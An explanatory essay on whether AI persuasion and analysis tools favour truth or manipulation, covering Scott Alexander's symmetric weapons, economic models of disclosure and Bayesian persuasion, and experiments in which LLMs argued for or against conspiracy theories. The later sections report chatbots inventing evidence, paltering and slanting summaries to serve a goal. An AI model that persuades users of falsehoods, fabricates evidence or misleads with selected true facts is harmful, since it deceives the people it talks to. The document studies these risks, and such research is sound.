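# Whether AI tools help truth-seekers or manipulators more, and whether the balance can be designed

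## Symmetric and truth-favouring tools

People have long had tools for changing one another's minds and for working out what to believe: pamphlets, statistics, cross-examination, advertising. Artificial intelligence adds new ones. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. It can argue a case, check a claim, summarise the evidence on a question or estimate the chance of a future event. By 2025 more than 700 million people used ChatGPT every week, and most of their messages asked for information or practical guidance, according to figures that Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) cite in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

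A tool is symmetric if it works about as well for someone promoting a falsehood as for someone promoting a truth. It is truth-favouring if it works better for whichever side is right. The difference matters because honest and dishonest people can mostly get the same software. Wider use of symmetric software strengthens every case equally and gives the truth no new advantage, while wider use of truth-favouring software should tend to improve what people believe.

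### Alexander's two kinds of weapon

The distinction comes from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. His essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017) replied to two writers who had lost some faith in the power of facts to persuade. Tim Harford had proposed compelling stories and documentaries to make people curious about science. Nathan Robinson, writing from the political left, had recommended rhetoric and emotional appeal.

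Alexander objected that the other side can do all of this too. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by tobacco-funded research. If both hire good film-makers, Alexander expects the films to be equally convincing, whatever the facts about smoking. Rhetoric worked for both Martin Luther King and Hitler. Violence is the clearest case, since its effect doesn't depend on which side uses it.

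He called these symmetric weapons, and he called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it is stronger in the hands of "the good guys". Under good conditions, he argued, they can present better evidence, cite more experts and appeal to more compelling moral principles. The phrase "the good guys" conflates being good with being right. Only being right matters here, so "truth-favouring" is the clearer name.

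Alexander argues that violence doesn't favour the right side, even if good causes attract more soldiers. Antifascists outnumber fascists because people rejected fascism on its merits, not because of the fighting. Similarly, a persuasion tool used mostly by honest people will spread mostly true beliefs, but it may still be symmetric, working equally well for dishonest people.

Alexander argues that without truth-favouring tools, the best anyone can hope for is to win "by coincidence". Either the left or the right may have the better speaker in a given year, and either the health agency or the tobacco company may make the better film. Over many contests each side wins about half the time, and smoking rates stay the same. He does not advise anyone to give up rhetoric, because a side that does so while its opponents keep using it puts itself at a disadvantage. His claim is about the long run,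 in which luck cancels out but even a slight advantage for truth can add up.

The kind of debate Alexander has in mind is rare and has to meet several minimum conditions. Two people with opposing views have a two-way conversation that both want to be in and hope to get something out of. They treat each other with respect, and each accepts that the other might be right. There is no cheering audience and no pressure to score points, and they can look up simple facts. They also agree on what they are debating and stick to it. Alexander concedes that even this kind of debate is slow, produces only partial victories and does not scale.

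An LLM changes the last of those difficulties, since it can hold patient private conversations with millions of people at once. It does not automatically meet the other conditions. A chatbot instructed to win the argument cannot be persuaded, so the exchange looks like mutual inquiry to the user but isn't.

Alexander also writes that logic, done right, "can only prove things that are true". This is guaranteed only if the premises are true, because a valid argument can reach a false conclusion from false premises. Whether debate favours truth therefore depends a good deal on whether the listener can check the premises.

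### When more argument leads away from the truth

Two years later, in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), Alexander questioned his own idea, asking whether reasoning might sometimes favour falsehood. Even if unlimited time, intelligence and evidence would always lead people to the truth, each extra hour of study may not bring them closer to it. On some questions the easy arguments support one answer and the hard arguments another, so a conscientious student moves away from the truth before moving towards it. Alexander calls such questions epistemic traps, and he suspects that on some of them nobody has yet studied enough to reach the point where further study helps.

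His first example is how his own view of the minimum wage changed. At fifteen he thought it obviously helped the poor, because it gave them money. By twenty he had learned from introductory economics that it destroys jobs. By twenty-five he had read studies suggesting it might not. By thirty he knew of a meta-analysis of 64 studies that found no harm, a review of more than a hundred that found strong harm, and two surveys of economists that had opposite results.

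Alexander also gives an example of how the setting affects a debate. He thinks that raising the pay of members of Congress and other high officials to a million dollars a year would cost each American about two dollars and return many times that through better decisions. But he thinks he would lose that argument on Twitter or daytime television, because an opponent can say "elitist shill" in a second, while the case for the policy takes several minutes. More debate in those settings would push opinion the wrong way unless the people debating also took more time or care.

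His largest example is British socialism around 1900. He writes that cleverer and better-read people were more likely to be socialists, and that the first good arguments against central planning were still a quarter of a century away.

Alexander's minimum-wage story shows opinion swinging back and forth, but he never says which answer is correct, so it cannot show reasoning favouring the wrong one. The other two cases depend on the reader sharing his verdicts on officials' pay and on communism, as he half admits about communism. The mechanism is still plausible. If a tool multiplies arguments without giving people more time or skill to judge them, it may favour whichever side is easier to state. Alexander denied that he was giving up on rationality. One of his remedies was a gentler competition between ideas, so that people have time to find the best defence of unpopular views.

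A contest can also reward things other than truth. LessWrong's entry *Asymmetric Weapons* includes a caveat from Davis Kingsley that violence favours the strong, shouting favours the loud and television advertising favours the rich. People tend to steer disputes towards the methods that favour them, often without noticing. A tool that favours neither truth nor falsehood can still heavily favour whoever has more money.

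### Could be used, equally useful, good overall

Arguments about whether a tool is symmetric often mix up three questions: whether both sides could use it at all, whether it is equally useful to both, and whether its total effect on society is good. "Symmetric" properly refers to the second. The third depends on who adopts the tool, how much they spend and what they do with it.

A dispute on LessWrong shows how easily people confuse symmetric tools with truth-favouring ones. Mikhail Samin's *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025) presented a chatbot that tries to convince people that future AI could kill everyone ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). In the comments, Samin said he had worked hard to make the bot give only correct and valid arguments. When a reader asked him to publish its prompts, the written instructions that steer it, he declined because others could put them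 to "low-integrity" uses. A critic replied that anyone with that worry should not have built the tool.

Another commenter objected that Alexander had been writing about techniques of argument. The commenter argued that a tool should count as symmetric only if it "is just as useful for" promoting falsehood, because almost every useful tool "could be used for" that. The bot might well rely on truth-favouring arguments, even if someone could adapt its code to make a bot that did not. Someone replied that the concern was how easily people could tweak the tool to make it symmetric.

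The defender has the stronger case on what the word means. Liars can use libraries and calculators, but that doesn't show that these tools help liars as much as they help everyone else. The rejoinder has more force for an LLM than for a book, though. Nobody can turn a sound proof into a proof of the opposite by changing its first page. But a chatbot's deployer, the person or organisation that sets an AI system's instructions and makes it available to others, may need to change little more than those instructions to make the same model argue the other side. We could therefore reach different verdicts on the bot as Samin configured it and on the underlying model.

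One reader asked whether LLMs are better or worse at convincing people that AI is no great risk than that it is. Samin's figures could not answer this, because they were ratings from 24 users who had all talked to a bot that argued one side. Even a two-sided trial would have shown only which conclusion was easier to persuade people of, because nobody has the ground truth on this question, meaning an answer known independently of what any speaker or judge says.

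A commenter in the thread doubted that people worried about AI could win a contest of debating bots against opponents with many billions of dollars to spend. Those opponents might win overall even if the bots favoured truth.

### Measuring the truth advantage

Lukas Finnveden put the idea in a form that researchers can test. His essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), on the website of the research group Forethought, is about how AI will affect the ways societies discover and pass on the truth. Under the heading "asymmetric persuasion", he compares AI's ability to persuade people of true things with its ability to persuade them of anything. He wants the first ability to be high relative to the second, since it is typically better for people to come to believe true things than false ones.

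Experiments usually set true claims directly against false ones. The truth advantage is then a difference between two measured effects, other things equal:

*truth advantage = average shift towards a true claim − average shift towards a false claim*

Suppose people rate their belief in various claims from 0 to 100, and the average starts at 50. When a chatbot argues for true claims, average belief in them rises to 62, a shift of 12 points. When it argues for false claims, average belief in them rises to 58, a shift of 8. The difference of 4 points is its truth advantage. A far more persuasive chatbot might shift belief by 20 points in both cases, which would make it symmetric.

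The total effect needs separate treatment because a tool that favours truth can still leave the public worse informed. With the same numbers, if dishonest users of the first chatbot hold two conversations for every one that honest users hold, they move people 16 points towards falsehood for every 12 points that honest users move them towards truth.

The truth advantage can also be negative. Jones and colleagues found that, in the final conversations of their first experiment, an LLM persuaded people 76% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one. The difference of minus 6 percentage points was too small to distinguish from chance.

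It is hard to keep other things equal when comparing how well a model persuades people of true and false claims. People who already half believe the true claims have less room to move towards them. The model may also try less hard when it has to lie. On the "web of lies" test in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, the models of the time seemed much better at persuading people of true things. Finnveden asked whether training for honesty might explain the gap. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, replied that as far as he knew the team had had no trouble getting the model to lie.

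How durable an advantage is depends on its source. If it exists because listeners notice that the arguments for false claims are weaker, it should survive a change of deployer. It is less secure if it comes from guardrails, the training and filters that developers use to make a model refuse harmful requests, because a deployer with enough control over the model may be able to remove them.

Post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from raw text, shapes how it behaves and can make it more honest or just more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports post-training Llama-8B, a small open model, with the help of another model trained to predict which messages would persuade people most. Llama-8B became at least as persuasive as GPT-4o, one of the leading models of its day. A message can score well for persuasiveness without being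 true. As Finnveden observes, it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true, so developers who train for what they can easily measure will tend to get persuasive power first.

### Persuasion and analysis

The tools discussed so far are persuasion tools, which change what other people believe. The person who sets one up usually chooses the conclusion in advance. One visitor to Samin's chatbot compared building advanced AI to Russian roulette with five of six chambers loaded, and suggested that this was reason enough to stop. The bot kept trying to convince the visitor that all six were loaded.

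Analysis tools change what the user knows by forecasting events, searching records, checking sums and looking for holes in an argument. In a comment on *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Dan of the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that teaches reasoning skills, applied Alexander's distinction to tools of this kind. A rationality technique, he wrote, helps people get more done when that is a good idea, while a productivity trick speeds up a mistaken project as readily as a sound one. By that standard, an analysis tool favours truth if its answers depend on the facts and not on the wishes of the person asking, as when an accurate forecaster gives a liar the same forecast as anyone else.

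The liar can still use the forecast. Manipulation works better when the manipulator knows what an audience fears, which arguments persuade it and what rivals will do next. Samin's bot asks for users' ages and professions, partly so that its makers can learn which framings work on which groups, and much of that knowledge would be just as useful to an opposing campaign. Sound research can also supply the misleading message itself. Alexander's 2017 essay repeats Harford's example of tobacco companies that paid for accurate studies of the other causes of disease to draw attention away from smoking. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering, and better analysis gives a palterer more true statements to choose from.

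Forethought's *AI for epistemics* (2026) raises the extreme possibility that elites keep a very accurate picture of the world for themselves and deliberately maintain a distorted one for everybody else. The analysis tools would still work perfectly well for the people who had them. Partly for this reason, Finnveden (2024) wants companies, governments and opposition parties to get strong analytical AI at about the same time, so that each can check what the others do with it.

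## When argument favours truth in theory

Alexander argued from examples, while economists have studied the same problem with mathematical models. In these models, a speaker who cares only about the outcome tries to influence a listener who wants to get the answer right. Economists ask when the listener learns the truth anyway. Most of their results describe an equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. These results are exact, but they hold only under certain assumptions, which AI can make more or less realistic.

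### Sellers who can prove their claims

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who knows several facts about a product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or because the law forbids false advertising. He earns a commission, so he wants the buyer to order as much as possible, and she orders more when she expects the product to be better. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything that matters to her decision.

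Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely, and the seller can prove its quality at no cost. If all sellers stayed silent, the buyer would expect the average, 3, so sellers of quality 4 and 5 would gain by proving theirs. Once they do, the buyer expects only 2 from a silent seller, which gives sellers of quality 3 a reason to prove theirs too.

| Sellers still silent | Quality the buyer expects from a silent seller | Sellers who now gain by proving their quality |
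|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Economists call this process unravelling. At the end, only the seller of quality 1 has nothing to gain from proof, so the buyer correctly assumes that a silent seller has the worst product. Vague claims don't help sellers either. If a seller proves only that his product is "at least 3", the buyer concludes that it is exactly 3, since a seller with a 4 would have proved it.

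In Milgrom's general proof, the salesman can always prove the exact truth, so he never settles for a report that leaves the buyer expecting less than the truth. But a rational buyer's expectations must be right on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high either.

The proof assumes a buyer who thinks about the seller's motives. A buyer who took silence at face value would still expect a quality of 3, so sellers of quality 1 and 2 could hide their low quality by staying silent. The buyer must also be willing to listen. Milgrom sets aside an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report and the seller therefore says nothing useful. He thinks it unreasonable to ignore precise information. But a public that has stopped believing any source may come close to that equilibrium.

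A less obvious assumption is that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. As Milgrom points out, this amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes what happens when she can't, because the seller's test sometimes gives no clear result. Suppose that 50 of 100 products are good and 50 are bad, and that the test works on 40 of each. The sellers of 40 good products prove it. The other 60 sellers stay silent: 40 know that their product is bad, and 20 have inconclusive tests, 10 of them for good products. A rational buyer should therefore give a silent seller's product a 10 in 60 chance of being good, about 17%. That estimate is too high for the 40 products whose sellers know they are bad, but the buyer can't tell them from the other 20, and unravelling stops.

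Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. If there are ten facts and she has time for three, in one equilibrium the salesman always reports the three most favourable, so she assumes the other seven are no better than the worst of those three. But she still cannot tell apart two products with the same three best facts, however much the rest differ.

This version is closer to the situation of someone talking to a chatbot. A speaker who uses an LLM to search thousands of studies can find three impressive facts in favour of almost any product or policy. Paltering then works on any listener who underestimates how many facts the speaker chose from, because she doesn't allow enough for the ones left out.

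### Speakers with opposed interests

An opposing speaker can partly make up for a listener's lack of scepticism. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated, well-informed listener may not need competition, because her scepticism can force disclosure from a single speaker. For a listener who lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition is not enough in general, but it can be if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

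As *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) describes their model, speakers can create uncertainty only by naming a set of possibilities that includes the real one. An unsophisticated listener reaches the right decision under these assumptions:

1. Every speaker knows the truth.
2. Speakers may be vague or silent, but they cannot say anything false.
3. Every speaker can prove the whole truth, at no cost.
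4. For every wrong decision the listener might make, at least one speaker prefers the decision she would make if she knew everything.
5. The listener accepts whatever a speaker proves and acts on it.

If the listener is about to decide wrongly, some speaker would prefer the right decision and can bring it about by proving the truth. Nobody can undo that proof, because nobody can prove anything inconsistent with it. A wrong decision therefore cannot occur in equilibrium, and the listener never has to work out why anyone stayed silent.

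In a variant of the earlier example, the seller of the product with five possible qualities has a rival who wants the buyer to think badly of it. The buyer is now naive and assumes the quality is in the middle of whatever range the speakers leave open. If the quality is 2 and nobody speaks, she expects 3, so the rival proves that it is 2. If the seller first says it is "at least 2", she expects 3.5, and the rival has even more to gain from the proof. If the quality is 4, the seller proves it. Whether the buyer's estimate is too high or too low, one of the two has a reason to correct it.

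If the rival is replaced with a second seller of the same product, the protection disappears. Both sellers want a high estimate, so neither will prove that the quality is 1 or 2, and the same would be true of ten sellers. The protection depends on whether someone stands to gain from correcting each possible error, not on the number of speakers. Similarly, a user who asks five chatbots the same question may hear no opposing argument if their deployers all profit from the same answer.

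The assumption that every speaker can prove the whole truth can be relaxed. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, looked for rules of inference that would let a listener reach full and correct conclusions even if she knows very little about the speakers' aims or strategies. They found that speakers need surprisingly little ability to prove their claims if the listener knows that the speakers' preferences conflict.

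Allowing false statements does more damage. In *Competition in Costly Talk*, Vaccari (2021) studied two perfectly informed speakers with conflicting interests who can lie, though larger lies reduce a speaker's payoff more. In some equilibria the listener still does as well as if she knew everything, but these equilibria depend on her holding beliefs that Vaccari considers unreasonable. With more sensible beliefs, she learns only part of the information.

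Adding a third speaker is one possible solution. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026), the listener believes whatever all but one of the speakers agree on. If everyone else is honest, a lone liar changes nothing and is worse off for having lied, so universal honesty is an equilibrium, although the paper does not show that people would reach it. The argument covers only speakers who act alone. Someone who runs a hundred AI accounts can make them agree on a falsehood, and a listener who trusts agreement will believe it. Honest users of the same LLM may also repeat the same mistake without coordinating.

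Competition can even make the listener worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, showed that the outcome depends on whether it is costly to hide or fake evidence or to disclose it. A speaker who knows something expects other people's evidence to bring the listener closer to it anyway. If hiding or faking evidence is costly, that expectation makes deception less worthwhile, and each speaker's openness encourages the others to be open. If disclosing evidence is costly, the same expectation tempts honest speakers to leave disclosure to others, and the listener may learn less from several speakers than from one.

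Laboratory evidence also gives reason for caution. In the experiments in *Trust me* (2022), sellers who could lie sent messages to buyers, and both groups ended up worse off when the sellers had to compete. The paper had suggested in advance that competition might push sellers of poor products to lie more, making everyone's messages less informative. This competition differs from the kind in Milgrom and Roberts's result because sellers who want to be chosen have a motive to exaggerate but no proof with which to refute one another.

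### A prosecutor who never lies

So far, speakers could only reveal or hide facts that already existed. A speaker who can decide which facts anyone will find out has more power. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge minds convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty equally, so she convicts whenever the chance of guilt is at least 50%. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and is assumed to convict.) The prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendant is guilty.

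The prosecutor chooses which tests to run, whom to call and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, so without an investigation she acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the guilty 30%.

The prosecutor does best with a deliberately imprecise investigation. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and 70 are innocent, the investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones, or three in seven.

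| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the result points to guilt, the defendant has a 30/60, or 50%, chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. When it points to innocence, the chance is zero. The judge therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent.

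The judge's beliefs are still right on average: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Rational updating fixes that average, but the prosecutor can choose how her beliefs are spread around it. He loses nothing by making her certain of innocence when she acquits, and he makes her only just convinced of guilt when she convicts. He can get at most 60 convictions, because adding one more innocent defendant to the 60 would bring the chance of guilt below one half. By the same arithmetic, if only 10% of defendants were guilty, he could get convictions in 20% of cases.

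The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Had she acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 cases and wrong about 30 guilty people. After the investigation she is again right in 70 cases, but the prosecutor has got her to convict 30 innocent people instead, an error he prefers.

Yet the truth advantage is large, at about 29 points. When the claim "this defendant is guilty" is true, the judge's estimate always rises from 30% to 50%, a gain of 20 points. When it is false, her estimate rises by 20 points three times in seven and falls by 30 points four times in seven, an average fall of about 9 points. A tool can therefore move beliefs towards the truth on average without improving decisions, if whoever designs the evidence knows the listener's threshold.

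Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the prosecutor may conceal results instead of having to report them, provided that whatever he does report is verifiable and the judge knows which investigation he chose. She treats silence as bad news, as Milgrom's buyer does. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication would serve the prosecutor better. So 60% is the highest conviction rate any persuader can get from a rational judge with these beliefs and aims, but the limit does not hold for a judge who reasons badly.

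Kamenica and Gentzkow give real cases that resemble the model. Tobacco companies commission outside studies of the health effects of smoking and can limit how precise those studies are. Schools choose coarse grading systems. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol any patients, so readers know what the investigation was. Readers can easily lose that knowledge, since an AI system could run a thousand analyses of the same data overnight and show them only the most favourable one. A reader who believes it was the only analysis is in a worse position than the judge.

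An opponent who can commission evidence weakens the prosecutor's position. Half of the 60 defendants whose test result points to guilt are innocent, and a defence lawyer would gain from a more accurate test that separates them from the guilty. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) gives a general argument for cases in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side can always reveal everything, so neither will accept less than it would get from full revelation. Since their gains and losses cancel out, neither can get more. Under certain conditions on what the two sides want, any remaining uncertainty would let one of them do better by producing its own evidence, so every equilibrium reveals everything. This requires that the defence can run its own tests as well as criticise the prosecutor's.

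### When a lie pays

Most real speakers can lie, and what deters them is the risk that someone will find out. A simplified illustration, with invented numbers, shows how that risk works. A lie gains its author *b* if nobody checks it and costs *c* if someone does. Let *q* be the chance of a check, and assume for now that checks always work. The lie is worth telling if

*(1 − q) × b − q × c > 0, which is the same as q < b / (b + c).*

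If a liar gains 10 when a lie goes unchecked and loses 40 when it is checked, lying benefits them on average as long as the chance of a check is below 10/50, or 20%.

AI can make claims easier to check, which raises the chance that someone checks them. If fact-checking software raises that chance from 5% to 30%, this lie is no longer worth telling. But if the software recognises only half the lies it examines, the chance of catching this one is 15%, and it is worth telling again. A correct verdict also has to reach the people who heard the claim, or the liar still benefits.

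AI also reduces the effort of producing claims, which the formula leaves out. If writing a convincing false report takes effort worth 5, the threshold falls from 20% to (10 − 5)/50, or 10%, and a 15% chance of a check is enough to deter it. Once an LLM can write the report with almost no effort, the threshold rises back to about 20%, and a 15% chance is no longer enough. Checkers also cover a smaller share of claims if AI increases the number of claims faster than it speeds up checking. A team that checks 1,000 claims a day covers 20% of 5,000. If AI lets the team check five times as many while the number of claims grows tenfold, it covers only 10%.

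The cost of getting caught, *c*, may change most. Vaccari lists lost reputation and credibility among the costs of misreporting, along with time and effort. A company that would gain 10 from a lie but lose 990 if caught will not lie even if the chance of a check is only just over 1%. An anonymous account that its owner can replace in a minute has almost nothing to lose. If *c* is zero, the threshold is 10/10, so lying is worthwhile unless a check is certain. The gain, *b*, can also change. If an LLM tailors the lie to each reader and *b* rises from 10 to 40, the threshold with a cost of 40 rises from 20% to 50%.

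Whether AI deters lying therefore depends on which of these quantities it changes faster, and for whom. Making facts easier to check does little about the salesman who presents only his three best facts or the prosecutor who chooses an imprecise test, because each of their statements would pass a fact-check. To catch them, someone has to ask what the salesman left out or why the prosecutor chose that test.

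### What to look for in a real tool

The models suggest four conditions that make a tool more likely to favour truth:

- Provable evidence: a speaker with a true claim can show something that a speaker with a false one cannot, such as a calculation that anyone can rerun or a passage that anyone can look up. A confident tone and a long list of references don't count if an LLM can produce them equally well for either side.
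- An opponent: for each error the listener might make, someone has both a motive to correct it and access to the evidence. Two copies of one model with opposite instructions may meet this condition, unless they share a blind spot.
- A listener who can check: she has the time and skill to test at least the decisive point, and some idea of what a speaker could have shown her but didn't. Interactive proofs, the theory behind having two AIs debate before a judge, reduce how much she has to check.
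- A cost for getting caught: it falls on whoever decides what the tool will argue, and it is large compared with the gain. Scoring rules impose such a cost on forecasters by penalising inaccurate probabilities.

A tool does not need to meet all four equally well. A good opponent can protect a listener who is not sceptical at all, while a sceptical listener who knows what evidence exists can manage without an opponent. Provable evidence is the hardest to replace, because without it an opponent can only contradict the speaker, and the listener has no way to check either claim.

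## Chatbots arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories explain important events as the secret work of powerful people. Many psychologists thought that evidence hardly moved those who believe them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they didn't answer each believer's own reasons. They had 2,190 believers discuss a theory with GPT-4 Turbo, an LLM from OpenAI, which tailored its evidence to what each person said. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* reports that this was four to five times what the team had expected, and that they re-checked all the data.

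The chatbot in that study argued only one side. It may have succeeded because the evidence supported that side, or because it could argue well for anything.

### The same chatbot on both sides

Researchers tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for both believing and doubting it. An LLM restated the theory in one sentence, and the participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued, so that their belief had room to rise or fall.

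The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued against the theory or one that argued for it, which they called "bunking". They told both chatbots to make the most compelling case they could, to argue as a confident expert and not to back down. In three of the four experiments, they also allowed both chatbots to invent evidence. Participants typically sent four or five messages over five to ten minutes, then rated the sentence again.

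The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, had retrained to refuse as little as possible. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot debunked it. The 1.5-point difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's guardrails in place, and produced similar results.

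These figures rest on the simplifying assumption that every theory is false. Participants chose their own theories, and some chose the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which scientists still disagree about. Others chose theories that the moon landings were faked or that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, where the evidence is far more one-sided. Strictly, the experiments compare arguing for a conspiracy theory with arguing against it, which for most of the well-known theories is close to comparing falsehood with truth.

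The chatbot's arguments for the theories contained more falsehoods than its arguments against them, but shifted people's beliefs at least as much. The researchers had an AI system with web access score each factual claim for accuracy from 0 to 100. When the retrained model promoted a theory, 26.5% of its supporting claims scored below 40, compared with 11.8% when it debunked one.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) helps explain why. The researchers changed one feature of the debunking chatbot at a time. Participants in this study believed their theory firmly, at about 82 out of 100 on average.

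| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its answers as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

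Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, so the other features may contribute smaller amounts. Still, evidence and reasoning seem to account for most of the effect, which fits other research on persuasion through large numbers of facts.

People respond to evidence, and the truth has more of it, but someone in the middle of a chat can't easily check what the chatbot tells them, and an invented fact can look just like a real one. This finding is therefore not clearly good news for truth. In the theory's terms, the speaker offers unproven evidence and the listener treats it as proven.

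### Telling the model to be accurate

The third experiment again used the standard GPT-4o, but without permission to invent evidence. Under the new instructions, the model "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments" and should aim to be both accurate and persuasive. This is the simplest kind of truth constraint, consisting of a few sentences in a prompt.

Debunking worked as well as before, lowering belief by 11 points. Promoting conspiracy theories raised belief by only 4.55 points, about a third of the earlier effect. Debunking therefore changed belief by about 6.4 points more than promotion did.

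Part of the change came from the model switching sides. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was told to promote a theory, it did not really do so. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Such conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average.

The other part came from weaker arguments. When the constrained model did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's and 57% as large as that of the model without guardrails.

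The model switched sides in 14.8% of conversations, where the effect averaged minus 14.4 points. For the overall average to be 4.55, the effect in the other 85.2% must have averaged about 7.8. Compared with the model without guardrails, weaker arguments therefore reduced the effect from 13.6 points to roughly 7.8, and switching sides reduced it further to 4.55. The researchers attribute most of the reduction to switching, but by their own numbers weaker arguments contributed more. This is also true, by a smaller margin, when the standard model is the baseline.

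A model might switch sides mainly on the theories with the least support, so the conversations where it complied would tend to cover theories that are easier to argue for. The researchers allowed for this by comparing those conversations only with debunking conversations in which the model would also have agreed to promote the theory. Debunking was still stronger by 3.1 points, but the range of uncertainty ran from almost zero to 6.1. This is fairly weak evidence that accurate arguments for these theories persuade people less than accurate arguments against them. The evidence that the instruction as a whole helps truth is much stronger.

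All of these comparisons are weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to a constrained or an unconstrained chatbot. They tested the constrained version in a separate experiment, without registering the analysis in advance, and its participants were on average eleven years younger than those in the previous experiment. Differences between the samples could have affected the results. But debunking had nearly the same effect in all three experiments, so a general difference in how easily people changed their minds probably doesn't explain the result.

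### Misleading people with true statements

The constrained chatbot still raised belief in conspiracy theories, and much of what it said was true. Even without the constraint, most of the claims GPT-4o made for the theories were accurate. Among conversations promoting the theories, the quarter with the highest average accuracy raised belief by 10.7 points with the model that had no guardrails, 11.5 with the standard model and 5.1 with the constrained one.

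A chatbot can also mislead people with true statements, which is called paltering. It can pick out suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put two true claims side by side so that they seem to imply a third. For example, it could tell someone that a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that President Kennedy was probably killed as the result of a conspiracy. A fact-checker who looked only at that statement would have to pass it, but the committee relied heavily on a sound recording that a National Academy of Sciences panel rejected as evidence in 1982.

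The truth constraint therefore applies to each statement separately, but the harm can come from the conclusion the statements support together. Milgrom's salesman had the same advantage when he presented his three best facts.

Newer models slant true information even when nobody asks them to mislead. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested twelve model configurations, including GPT-5.4, on 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each scenario supplied six facts, three in favour and three against. The model first summarised them neutrally, then again in a role such as an enrolment adviser whose university wanted more students.

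The models hardly ever dropped more of the unfavourable facts when they had such a goal, but they did change the order and wording. GPT-5.4 put a favourable fact ahead of an unfavourable one about 6 percentage points more often than in its neutral summaries, and the version of DeepSeek v4 that reasons before answering did so about 17 points more often. Every model changed its wording. For example, a cost of up to $8,900 could become "just $8,900", which keeps the number but changes how it sounds.

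The test scored the summaries, not their effect on readers, so the harm may be small. It also gave the models little opportunity to omit facts. Leaving out one of six facts is easy to notice, but a model drawing on the whole record of the Kennedy assassination has to leave out nearly everything, and a slant in what it chooses would be much harder to see.

### Four models with the same instructions

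The fourth experiment compared four then-leading models, all since superseded: Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), Gemini 3 Pro (Google), Grok 4 (xAI) and GPT-5.2 (OpenAI). Each had its developer's normal guardrails. The prompts again allowed the models to invent evidence, so any constraint had to come from the models themselves. The table covers the conversations in which the researchers told the model to promote the theory.

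| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False claims among those it made for its case | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. Someone who tried to use it to spread such a theory would, on average, have countered it instead.

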